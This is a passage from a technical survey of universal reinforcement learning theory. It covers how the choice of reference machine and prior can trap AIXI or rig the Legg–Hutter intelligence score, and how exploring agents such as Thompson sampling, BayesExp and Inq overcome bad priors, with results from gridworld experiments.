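|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 11 |
| 01 | 00 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 11 | 10 | 00 |

Both columns contain the same four sequences in a different order. All pads have the same length, so they carry equal weight, and the mixture adds up the same four terms whatever the agent does. Its forecast of the first m percepts therefore doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

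The agent is like someone using a machine with two buttons, where a fair coin decides before every press which button does what. Each button is equally likely to be the better one. Learning doesn't help, because the next bit of the pad can't be predicted from the earlier ones. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, the pad shifts the agent's choice around a circle of actions, and the rest of the proof is the same.

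This construction is more limited than the dogmatic prior. It needs a new machine for each lifetime, and no program on that machine is shorter than the lifetime. If an agent lives for 200 steps on a machine built for 100, the pad runs out halfway and the agent's actions begin to matter.

### The Gödel prior

Leike added a third construction in 2016, aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the value it will achieve. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their value. For each decision, it runs the programs it has kept and takes the action with the highest estimate.

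The proofs need a formal system, and Leike uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Leike builds this limitation into the reference machine. Let q be a program that lists the consequences of the axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. The new machine U′ runs q for k steps before it produces its output at step k. If q has halted, U′ outputs a promised value of 2, an impossible value because values never exceed 1. Otherwise it behaves exactly like U.

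If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts and the two machines always give the same output. But Peano arithmetic can't prove this for all steps at once. It can prove that if q did halt, every program would eventually overstate its value, so none would qualify. If it could also prove that some program qualifies, it could prove that q never halts, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules that out, so AIXItl finds no qualifying program, however large its limits on time, program length and proof length, and never acts.

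Unlike the dogmatic prior, this one doesn't alter any beliefs. U and U′ produce the same outputs, so they give every environment the same weight, and AIXI would behave identically on either. Only an agent that has to prove things about its machine is affected. Leike concluded that the formal system gives AIXItl another way to fail, on top of the problems it shares with AIXI. He also considered AIXItl needlessly complicated, since simpler computable approximations converge to AIXI as they get more computing time.

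### Bandits, decision processes and sequence prediction

The dogmatic prior resolves the question that Orseau's theorem left open. It can keep AIXI on any bandit arm, or in any loop of a Markov decision process, that has a positive expected reward. For example, with ε = 0.01, a robot that earns 0.05 per step by circling a corridor will not enter the next room, where it could earn 1.

Leike and Hutter also consider sequence prediction, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. Let π be a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π then earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

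The agent fails even though it forecasts well. It can infer each bit from its reward, and the ordinary mixture inside its prior learns the sequence as well as any Solomonoff predictor. The agent comes to know the right answer but still gives the wrong one two times out of three, because it believes that answering correctly when the policy dictates a wrong answer would send it to hell. With γ = 0.95, following the policy has a value of at least 0.316 even just before two wrong answers, far more than the 0.0099 the agent could expect from deviating.

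Leike and Hutter point out that the threat does not work on an agent with a horizon of 1, which at every step cares only about the next reward. Suppose π calls for an answer that the agent considers 99.9 percent likely to be wrong. Obeying then has an expected reward of 0.001, while the correct answer has one of almost 0.0099, so the agent gives the correct answer, receives its reward and learns that hell was not real. Hutter had already proved that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with this horizon.

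Their other exception concerns agents that consider only ergodic Markov decision processes, in which every mistake is reversible, and whose effective horizon grows without limit. Hutter had shown that a Bayesian agent of this kind is strongly asymptotically optimal. The result needs both conditions. Reversibility keeps hell out of the class, so no reweighting can deter the agent from exploring by making hell seem likely. The growing horizon ensures that a test eventually becomes worthwhile. For example, the earlier agent that put odds of 1,024 to 1 against lever B refused to try it when γ was 0.95. A single pull risks half a unit of reward, and success would bring an extra half unit at every later step, so the test becomes worthwhile once the horizon exceeds about 1,000 steps.

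Leike stresses that this exception depends on which environments the agent considers possible, so it is not enough for the true environment to be ergodic. AIXI's class always includes hell, and under a dogmatic prior, departing from the prescribed policy is worth at most 0.0099, however long the horizon. AIXI can therefore stay on a bad arm of a bandit forever, even though trying the other arm would do no lasting harm.

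### A dogmatic agent in a gridworld

John Aslanides tested a dogmatic prior in software for his thesis *AIXIjs*, which Leike and Hutter supervised. He used a Bayesian agent with a small class of environments in place of AIXI. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid of 10 by 10 tiles and loses 1 point at each step. A dispenser somewhere in the grid looks like an empty tile but gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends on it. In the standard setup, the agent plans six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures, discounts with γ = 0.99, and runs for 200 steps. Aslanides usually averaged the results over 50 runs.

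For the dogmatic test, Aslanides gave the agent a strong belief (99 percent in the online demo) that the tiles next to it were traps. In a trap, the agent would be stuck forever and lose 5 points per step, while waiting in the corner would lose it only 1 point per step. The grid contained no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the entire simulation and never collected a positive reward.

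An agent that waits for 200 steps loses 1 point per step, or 200 points in total. An agent that reached a dispenser 20 steps away and stayed there would have finished with more than 13,000 points.

A rough calculation shows how strong the belief has to be. A trap costs 5 points per step, and the best alternative, a dispenser on the very next tile, would bring in about 75. If p is the probability of a trap, moving can beat waiting only if

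$$-5p + 75(1-p) > -1$$

which requires p to be below 0.95. At 99 percent the agent stays put even if it is sure that the only alternative to a trap is a dispenser. The experiment therefore illustrates the theorem in a case simple enough to work out by hand, and doesn't tell us how often a prior chosen for other reasons would have this effect.

Aslanides also ran the agent with less extreme priors. In one model it knew the layout of the maze and that there was exactly one dispenser, and considered every possible location equally likely. In another it treated each tile separately, giving each a one in four chance of being a trap. Neither prior kept it in the corner. With the first model, the agent stopped exploring as soon as it found the dispenser. With the second, it sometimes found the dispenser and then left to look for more.

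Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared similar models in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and again found that the agent explored more of the grid when it treated the tiles separately. In the thesis, the agent earned more reward when it knew the maze, but in the later paper it earned more when it did not.

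## What the 2015 results did to the intelligence score

The Legg–Hutter score has its own universal prior, so the reweighting that changes an agent's behavior can also change its score. The subscript in Υ_ξ shows which universal mixture a score uses.

Leike and Hutter proved that changing the mixture can move AIXI from the top of the intelligence scale to almost the bottom, and can move nearly any other policy to the top.

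### A score rigged against AIXI

Consider an environment ν in which only the first action matters. Action α leads to heaven and action β leads to hell. By the lemma on mixtures, one can give this environment nearly all the weight and still have a universal mixture:

$$\xi' = 0.999\,\nu + 0.001\,\xi$$

A policy scores above 0.999 if it begins with α and below 0.001 if it begins with β. Everything the agent does after its first move, in every other computable environment, can change its score by at most 0.001. An excellent planner that begins with β therefore scores lower than a policy that plays α forever.

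To rig the score against a particular AIXI, one needs to know only its first action. Put hell behind that action and heaven behind all the others, and give this environment a weight of 1 − ε. Then AIXI's score is

$$\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi_\xi^*) = (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 + \varepsilon\, V_\xi^{\pi_\xi^*} \le \varepsilon$$

while any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. An AIXI built on ξ′ would choose one of those other actions and get the highest score.

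### AIXIs that score near the minimum

One can also change AIXI's prior while keeping the score fixed. The policy that minimises expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister, gets the lowest possible score. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring high, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a perfect minimiser into a perfect maximiser.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, but the policy that minimises the intelligence score is, like AIXI, not computable. Leike and Hutter therefore use a computable policy that stores the minimiser's early actions in a table. With γ = 0.95, a policy that copies the minimiser for 90 steps and then repeats one fixed action scores within 0.01 of the minimum, because later rewards hardly count. If there are two possible percepts, the table needs about 10²⁷ entries. Some program contains this table because it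 is finite, even though nobody could fill it in.

The same method works for any policy, including AIXI, so computable policies can come arbitrarily close to every attainable score. An agent could do well on a Legg–Hutter test by memorizing enough of AIXI's early actions.

The rest of the proof adds two small errors. Some computable policy scores within 0.01 of the minimum, and a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI's value within 0.01 of that policy's in every environment. AIXI then scores within 0.02 of the minimum, and choosing smaller errors brings its score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

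### A high score for doing nothing

The dogmatic prior can define the score as well as the agent. Let π be the policy "do nothing", and let ξ′ be a mixture under which AIXI's value stays within ε of π's in every environment. One of these environments is ξ′ itself, where AIXI has the maximal score by definition, so doing nothing scores within ε of the maximum. The same holds for every computable policy, with ξ′ chosen for that policy.

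The highest possible score under the dogmatic mixture may be low. If doing nothing scores 0.2 under the ordinary mixture, it still scores about 0.2 under the dogmatic one, and no other policy scores much higher. But a different reweighting can give any computable policy a score close to 1. For example, the new mixture can put a weight of 0.999 on an environment that gives reward 1 as long as the agent follows the policy, and reward 0 forever once it departs. The policy then scores above 0.999. With γ = 0.95, an agent that first departs at step 11 scores about 0.40, and one that departs immediately scores below 0.001.

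So the score ranks policies only relative to a prior. Leike and Hutter called the score highly subjective, whereas in *Universal Intelligence* Legg and Hutter had counted its independence from subjective criteria as a strength.

### Gaps between scores

Leike and Hutter also remarked in 2015 that there can be large gaps between the scores deterministic policies can attain. These policies always take the same action after the same history. In the heaven-or-hell example, none of them scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

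Leike revised the remark in his 2016 thesis, where policies may also act at random. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between α and β scores about 0.5. More generally, a policy can reach any score between the minimum and the maximum by following the best policy with some probability and the worst policy otherwise. If scores run from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, a score of 0.3 requires following the best policy with probability 0.25. The remark about gaps therefore applies only to deterministic policies. The result about computable policies still holds, since computable random policies also come arbitrarily close to every score between the minimum and the maximum.

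### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality compares policies one environment at a time, so it needs no weights, but it can't distinguish between policies in the class of all computable environments. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior, and Leike and Hutter showed that every other policy is also Pareto optimal in that class.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some policy π̃ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Since their values differ in some environment, there must be a history that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions, at some step k. Some discount weight must remain at step k, or the different actions could not affect the policies' values.

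Now define an environment μ that reproduces the percepts of this shared history up to step k, whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes π's action, μ gives reward 1 forever. If it takes any other action, μ gives reward 0 forever. The two policies earn the same rewards before step k, so the difference between their values is all the discount weight from step k onwards:

$$V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\tilde\pi} = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}\gamma_t > 0$$

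If γ = 0.95 and π and π̃ first disagree at step 11, π is ahead by about 0.60. This contradicts the assumption that π̃ does at least as well everywhere, so no such π̃ exists.

Leike and Hutter call μ a "buddy environment" because π earns more reward in it than a rival policy does. The environment μ is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many states, so the result holds even in much smaller classes of environments. In his thesis, Leike extended the proof to random policies by rewarding an action that π takes with a higher probability than its rival does.

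AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is a policy that does nothing, which means Pareto optimality doesn't show that AIXI is better than other policies. To call one policy better overall, we have to decide how much weight to give each environment, and that requires a prior.

### What remained of the optimality results

Leike and Hutter listed the notions of optimality that theorists had proposed for general agents, along with the problem they saw in each:

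| Notion | What it requires | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest value in μ | The agent would have to know μ in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy has it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest value averaged over environments with prior weights | It depends on the reference machine |
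| Self-optimizing | A value that approaches the best possible in every environment, whatever the history | No policy has it in the class of all computable environments |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | A gap to the best value that vanishes | No deterministic policy has it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | A gap that vanishes on average | AIXI lacks it, though another agent has it |

An agent is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the maximal Legg–Hutter score, so AIXI is guaranteed to be balanced Pareto optimal only under its own prior. Leike and Hutter concluded that no optimality result for AIXI was both nontrivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine, and they called AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

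Leike considered two more candidates in his thesis. The first requires the agent's value to be close to the best with high probability after some fixed number of steps. He thought concrete guarantees of this were probably impossible for such a large class of environments. The second requires the agent's regret, its total shortfall from the best policy in hindsight, to grow more slowly than time. No agent can guarantee this in general, because a single wrong move into hell can make it lose one unit of reward at every later step.

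This left asymptotic optimality as the only criterion Leike considered both objective and nontrivial. It doesn't depend on the prior, because it ignores how the agent performs in any finite period. In 2015, he and Hutter had already doubted that weak asymptotic optimality was a good criterion, partly because an agent can satisfy it by entering a trap where no policy can do well.

### Hibbard's earlier warning

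Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they reported that the ranking of simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Bill Hibbard proved that for any environment μ, one can construct a reference machine on which μ alone almost completely determines every agent's score.

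On his machine, the one-bit program "1" computes μ, which gives μ a weight of 1/2. A program that starts with between 1 and n zeros followed by a 1 never halts. An ordinary program runs only if n + 1 zeros are put in front of it, so with n = 10, all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048. An agent with a value of 0.9 in μ then scores about 0.45, and an agent with a value of 0.2 scores about 0.10, however well either does in other environments.

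Hibbard also described a way to rig the score before Leike and Hutter did. His environment gives AIXI reward 0 at each of the first n steps and gives a rival reward 1, using a finite table of AIXI's possible behavior. If most of the discount weight falls on those steps and the environment gets the one-bit program, the rival can outscore AIXI. Leike and Hutter needed only AIXI's first action and could give their environment almost all the weight. Their results on dogmatic AIXIs and on high scores for any computable policy went beyond Hibbard's.

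Weighting all environments equally would not avoid the problem, at least for finite environments that never return to an earlier state. Hibbard proved that every agent then gets the same score. His proof groups environments that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent visits that state at most once and cannot tell beforehand which of these environments it is in, so every possible reward for that action is equally likely. If the rewards are 0 and 1, all agents score 0.5. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem that all optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems.

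Hibbard's two results show a tradeoff in choosing the weights. With equal weights, the past gives no information about the future, so good and bad learners get the same score. Weights based on program length make learning possible, but the score then depends on the machine again.

Hibbard also objected to favoring short programs because Occam's razor is a reason to prefer them as answers, whereas the programs in an intelligence test are the questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. He acknowledged in the 2008 version that longer programs can't always count for more in an infinite list of environments, since weights with a finite total must eventually shrink towards zero. The shorter 2009 conference version includes the objection even though reviewers discouraged it.

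### A practical test on one small machine

Shane Legg and Joel Veness accepted that bad machines exist, but expected a simple and natural one to give sensible results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they tested this with BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They added a ninth that produces random values, so that environments could involve chance.

Legg and Veness's test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), generates programs at random and uses each one as an environment. Each additional bit makes a program half as likely, so the sampling already weights environments by simplicity. At each step the program reads the agent's current and recent actions, then writes a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle. They averaged rewards over episodes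 of fixed length, usually without discounting. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are negated, so an agent that acts at random scores 0.

They compared six kinds of agent, using 10,000 samples for all but the slowest:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations.
- Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation.
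- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

In episodes of 100,000 steps, the scores rose in this order. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter episodes, while the others kept their ranking. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score, but letting it learn larger models helped only up to a point.

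Legg and Veness then tried BF with 2, 10 and 20 tape symbols instead of 5, swapped the order of rewards and observations, and allowed more computing time. The results stayed qualitatively the same. They still called dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, and noted that BF was the only reference machine they had tried.

These results are compatible with the 2015 proofs. Leike and Hutter showed what happens when someone designs a prior around a particular policy, while Legg and Veness picked a simple language, BF, and found that it ranked familiar agents sensibly. They tried only close variants of BF, so their test gives little evidence about reference machines with very different designs.

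They assumed that AIXI would score highly on any reference machine if it could first train on sample environments. Training would probably help an ordinary AIXI against a rigged first move, since a few bad episodes could teach it to start differently. But training may not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which would follow its prescribed policy during training too, as long as it expected that policy to keep earning a little reward.

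### Scores that treat reward and punishment alike

The bit that negates rewards in AIQ later became the basis of a theory. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards between −1 and 1, so an environment can punish an agent. It defines an environment's dual as the same environment with every reward's sign reversed. An agent's dual behaves as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa.

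An agent that earns 0.6 in some environment has a dual that earns −0.6 in the environment's dual. Alexander and Hutter call a reference machine symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its dual. Any machine can be made symmetric by starting each program with a keyword, POS or NEG, that fixes the sign of the rewards. On such a machine,

$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$$

where π̄ is the dual of π. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. If an agent that always presses the same button earns 0.6 by luck in one environment, it loses 0.6 in the dual environment, which has the same weight.

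In 2015, Leike and Hutter asked what properties a good reference machine should have, and Alexander and Hutter later offered symmetry as one answer. With a symmetric reference machine, a policy that does nothing regardless of its rewards always scores 0, so doing nothing can't be nearly the most intelligent policy.

A symmetric machine can still be rigged. Suppose an environment starts with a reward of 0.01, after which action A gives 0.9 and action B gives −0.9. Its dual starts with −0.01, after which A gives −0.9 and B gives 0.9. An agent that chooses A after a positive first reward and B after a negative one averages 0.9 over the pair, while an agent that does the opposite averages −0.9. A symmetric machine can give this pair most of the weight, so a single arbitrary habit can decide the ranking. Alexander and Hutter used a symmetric machine dominated by one environment and its dual to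 show that no program can always determine whether an agent's score is positive.

Alexander and Hutter also left open whether a very negative score should count as low intelligence. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know as much as someone who gets every answer right. Taking the absolute value of the score would give a high rating to an agent that consistently finds the worst outcomes. They considered the measure valid with or without the absolute value.

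Even a slight asymmetry can greatly affect the score. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, described machines that are symmetric except for one environment and its dual. If these have complexities of 1 and 2 bits respectively, the score of any agent that ignores rewards is exactly a quarter of its total reward in that one environment, because all the other environments cancel out with their duals.

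Their example is a "Garden of Eden" that gives an initial reward of 1 and takes it back if the agent ever performs a forbidden action. One agent performs it with probability 1 percent at each step and another with probability 99 percent. Over infinite time both are certain to perform it, so both score 0, although the first seems clearly better. Alexander and Pedersen proposed distinguishing them with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. This breaks the tie, but the score still depends on the choice of machine as much as before.

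In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander had earlier suggested comparing agents directly without assigning them scores, partly because the Legg–Hutter score depends on the choice of machine. He also doubted that anyone would prove interesting structural properties of that score without relying on the specific choices behind it. His later symmetry theorem does rely on such a choice, since it requires a symmetric machine.

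### How researchers use the score in 2026

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg, Hutter and Orseau, uses the score to describe levels of machine intelligence. It places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of a median human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks, and AIXI is at the theoretical top of the scale.

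They say that this use of the score is "not literal". They compute no scores and set no thresholds, and need only the idea of a continuum on which ASI lies well above AGI. The rigged priors matter less for this purpose, because a system that does better at nearly everything people care about will score higher under any prior that gives most of its weight to those tasks. The 2015 results show that this does not hold for every universal prior.

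The DeepMind paper discusses the choice of machine only briefly. It notes that researchers often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit because of the invariance theorem, which does not extend to AIXI's behavior or to the ranking of agents. It adds that the choice may matter in practice, and suggests a possible remedy: collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it.

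## Agents that explore enough to overcome their prior, 2012 to 2019

Better training data can improve an agent's beliefs, and so can changing how the agent explores while leaving its prior alone. AIXI explores only when it expects more reward from doing so, and a bad prior can keep that expectation low forever. Between 2012 and 2019, theorists described four agents that explore for other reasons and proved that each is asymptotically optimal in some sense.

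Such an agent can never permanently stop exploring in a class of environments as broad as AIXI's, and Leike explains that it must explore for an entire effective horizon at a time. An agent that always turns back after 50 steps will never find a reward at the end of a 90-step path.

### Optimistic agents

The agent in Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) uses no prior weights. It starts with a finite list of deterministic environments, picks the one with the highest value among those consistent with its history, and follows the best policy for that environment. When a percept contradicts the environment, the agent removes it from the list and chooses again.

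Given the two levers, this agent pulls B immediately, because it acts only on the most rewarding possibility and 1 is more than 0.5. The odds of 1,024 to 1 against B don't change its choice, and adding a hell environment to the list wouldn't either.

If no percept ever contradicts the chosen environment, the agent receives exactly the rewards it expected. No policy could earn more in any environment still on the list, and the true environment is always on it, so the agent acts optimally even if it chose the wrong environment. Each contradiction shortens the list, so after finitely many contradictions the agent is optimal at every step.

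This argument also limits the number of bad steps. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's value is more than ε below the best possible for at most

$$N \cdot \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, where N is the number of environments on the list. For 100 environments, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, that is about 9,200 steps.

When chance is involved, a percept may make an environment less likely without ruling it out. The agent therefore drops any environment that gives the history less than z times the highest probability that any environment on the list gives it. For N environments, the probability of dropping the true one is at most z(N − 1). With 100 environments and z = 0.0001, the agent has at least a 99 percent chance of eventually staying within any given distance of the best value.

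Sunehag and Hutter extended the result to some infinite classes, such as all Markov decision processes with a given number of states, but not to the class of all computable environments. That class always contains an environment that is consistent with the history and gives reward 1 forever from the next step on, so the agent would never run out of such environments to try.

### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from his 2013 doctoral thesis, handles much larger classes. It combines AIXI with an agent that seeks information instead of reward. Information gain measures how much the agent's weights change as its history grows from h to h′:

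$$\text{IG} = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h')\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

An agent that begins with even odds between two environments and finds out which is true gains 1 bit.

At each step, BayesExp calculates the most information it could expect to gain within its effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one step. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

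This lets the agent escape a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the odds on hell stay at 100 to 1 while the agent obeys, so it still expects to gain about 0.08 bits from resolving the remaining uncertainty. Meanwhile, the threshold for exploring keeps falling. If the threshold at step t is 1/√t bits and a single departure would settle the matter, the agent disobeys by about step 160 and discovers that hell was not real.

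Exploration becomes rare because the amount left to learn is limited. Suppose the prior contains 20 bits of uncertainty. Every exploration phase up to step t has an expected gain of more than 1/√t bits, so the agent can expect at most 20√t such phases. If γ = 0.95 and each phase lasts until only a fraction 1/√t of the discount weight remains, these phases take up at most 4.5 percent of the first ten billion steps and 0.5 percent of the first trillion.

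BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age does not.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for choosing between treatments or slot machines. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested it for general environments in 2010, but their convergence proof needed a finite class of environments and strong assumptions. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and colleagues, 2016) removed those restrictions.

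A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then updates its weights and draws again. An environment with a weight of 1 percent therefore determines the agent's behavior about 1 percent of the time, whereas it may never affect the choices of AIXI, which averages over all environments.

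In the lever example, the odds are 1,024 to 1 against B, so on average one draw in 1,025 picks the environment where B is better. If the agent follows each draw for 90 steps, it first pulls B after about 92,000 steps on average and then stays with it, whereas AIXI with γ = 0.95 never pulls B.

A dogmatic prior works in a similar way. With ε = 0.01, the agent draws the hell environment, whose best policy is to obey, about 99 percent of the time. The rest of the draws come from the ordinary mixture. If the best policy for half of those involves disobeying, the agent will disobey about once in 200 draws, or once in 18,000 steps. More generally, the weight of the true environment never tends to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and trying the best policy for it. If that policy involves disobeying, the agent disobeys and sees that no hell follows.

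Leike gives an intuitive argument for why this leads to good behavior. Some environments make the agent expect too much reward, and when it acts on one of them, the disappointing results lower that environment's weight. Others make it expect too little. Acting on those may teach it nothing, as with lever A, but whenever the agent draws the true environment or a similar one, it earns more than the pessimistic environments predict, and their weight falls. The full proof uses a different method because a poor reward in a random environment may just be bad luck.

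Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero. The result holds in every countable class of environments and under any discount. The agent can still make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as their probability tends to zero. Leike left open whether the agent is also weakly asymptotically optimal, although later papers describe it that way.

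Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it commits to each environment it draws. Suppose that staying put always gives a reward of 1/2, but that two steps along a side path might someday lead to a reward of 1. The agent will check the path again and again, forever. If the path is closed, the best choice after one step is to turn back, which has a value of 0.45 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent takes the second step anyway, so its value is at most 0.405, and it loses at least 0.045 every time it checks a closed path.

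Leike also linked this guarantee to regret. An environment is recoverable if the future reward lost by having acted badly until step t shrinks to zero as t grows. In such an environment, and with a suitable discount, Thompson sampling's average regret per step tends to zero. Recoverability is a demanding condition under geometric discounting, because the horizon stays fixed and recovery must therefore become ever faster. It is easier to meet under a discount whose horizon grows slowly.

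Exploration can lose a lot of reward even when nothing goes wrong. In another of Leike's examples, one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.95 stays with the first arm and loses about 1 unit of reward over 100 steps, while Thompson sampling searches for the arm that gives 1 and loses about 50.

### Inq and strong asymptotic optimality

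The 2011 proof that strong asymptotic optimality is impossible covers only deterministic policies, as Leike stressed in his 2016 thesis. Leike and Hutter's claim a year earlier was too broad because it listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible without this restriction.

This proof does not apply to an agent that explores at random, because such an agent never has to stop exploring. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores infinitely often, even though that probability tends to zero.

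Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter used this idea in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, considers expeditions of every length m, each planned to gain as much information as possible. It takes the next action of an m-step expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

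where η is a constant. The upper limit is 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 for two steps and 1/36 for three. Inq also considers continuing expeditions that it could have begun earlier. When it doesn't explore, it acts like AIXI.

Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition, whereas BayesExp and Thompson sampling commit to the whole expedition. A long expedition that loses reward therefore can't keep lowering Inq's value.

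The prior must have finite entropy, so that there is only a finite amount of information to gain. Cohen, Catt and Hutter ensure this by making the weights fall slightly faster with program length than in the standard universal prior. The expected information gain from even the most informative expedition of any given length then tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Inq can therefore eventually predict the results of every plan of that length, including the best one, and its ordinary reward-seeking choices become optimal.

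With probability 1, Inq's value approaches the best possible value in every computable environment, provided its effective horizon stays bounded. Cohen, Catt and Hutter suspect that no agent can achieve this with an unbounded horizon, because the horizon might grow faster than the agent can learn about the distant future. Inq is not computable, and no computable agent could have the same guarantee.

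### Gridworld experiments

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with a plain Bayesian agent. They reused the 10 by 10 grid and standard settings of the dogmatic-prior test, including a planner that looks only six steps ahead, but gave both agents uniform priors.

Thompson sampling earned less reward on average than the Bayesian agent, and its results varied widely. After each draw, it planned to walk to one tile and wait there for six steps. But a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 fails twice in a row only one time in 16, so two steps were usually enough to check a tile, and most of the waiting was wasted. When the drawn location was more than six steps away, it was beyond the planner's horizon, and the agent had no useful plan. The Bayesian agent kept moving, because each empty tile it visited made the unvisited ones more likely to hold the dispenser.

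Thompson sampling needs less computation because it plans with one environment at a time. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and planned ten steps ahead.

In 2019, Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Inq against BayesExp and Thompson sampling with the same planning limits, discount and number of runs. They set η to 1 and used a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. All three agents did about equally well on a 10 by 10 grid. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp performed similarly and both beat Thompson sampling. The planning limit probably hurt Thompson sampling more on the larger grid. In an open grid, 28 tiles lie within six steps of a corner, which is 28 percent of the smaller grid and 7 percent of the larger one.

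These experiments provide little evidence about the theorems. With γ = 0.99, the remaining discount weight takes about 460 steps to fall to 1 percent, but the agents planned only six steps ahead. Neither comparison used a dogmatic prior. The experiments show how quickly the agents search a small maze, and the Bayesian agent did this well despite having the weakest guarantee.

### Newer guarantees, 2025 and 2026

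*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent whose exploration never fades because it acts at random with a constant probability. If that probability is 0.01, it makes about 10,000 random choices in every million steps. Otherwise, it uses Bayesian prediction to estimate how much reward will follow each available action over a fixed number of steps, without modeling the environment, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

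With probability 1, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays below about ε. Suitable settings for the agent can make ε as small as desired, whereas no deterministic policy can guarantee a gap below 1/4. The result assumes that the prior gives some weight to the true relation between the agent's actions and its later rewards. This is hard to arrange because those rewards depend on the agent's own future behavior. Kim and Lee's method gave a similar guarantee for Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions, without the special assumptions of an earlier proof.

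The convergence result of Meulemans and colleagues shows only that their agents, which also predict their own actions, come close to responding optimally to their own beliefs. AIXI with a dogmatic prior already does that, so this result alone doesn't rule out dogmatic behavior.

### No deadline

Asymptotic optimality puts no limit on how long an agent may take to approach optimal behavior. Of the four agents from 2012 to 2019, only the optimistic one has a bound on its number of bad steps, and only for a finite list of deterministic environments. Leike concluded that such bounds are impossible in the general setting without additional assumptions.

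A bad prior can make the delay arbitrarily long. If the odds against lever B are 2⁶⁰ to 1, Thompson sampling needs about 10²⁰ steps on average to try it, which would take over three million years at a million steps per second. Each doubling of the odds doubles the wait. BayesExp has the same problem. If the odds on hell are a million to one, resolving the uncertainty yields only about 0.00002 bits of information on average, so with a threshold of 1/√t, BayesExp won't explore until about step 2.2 billion.

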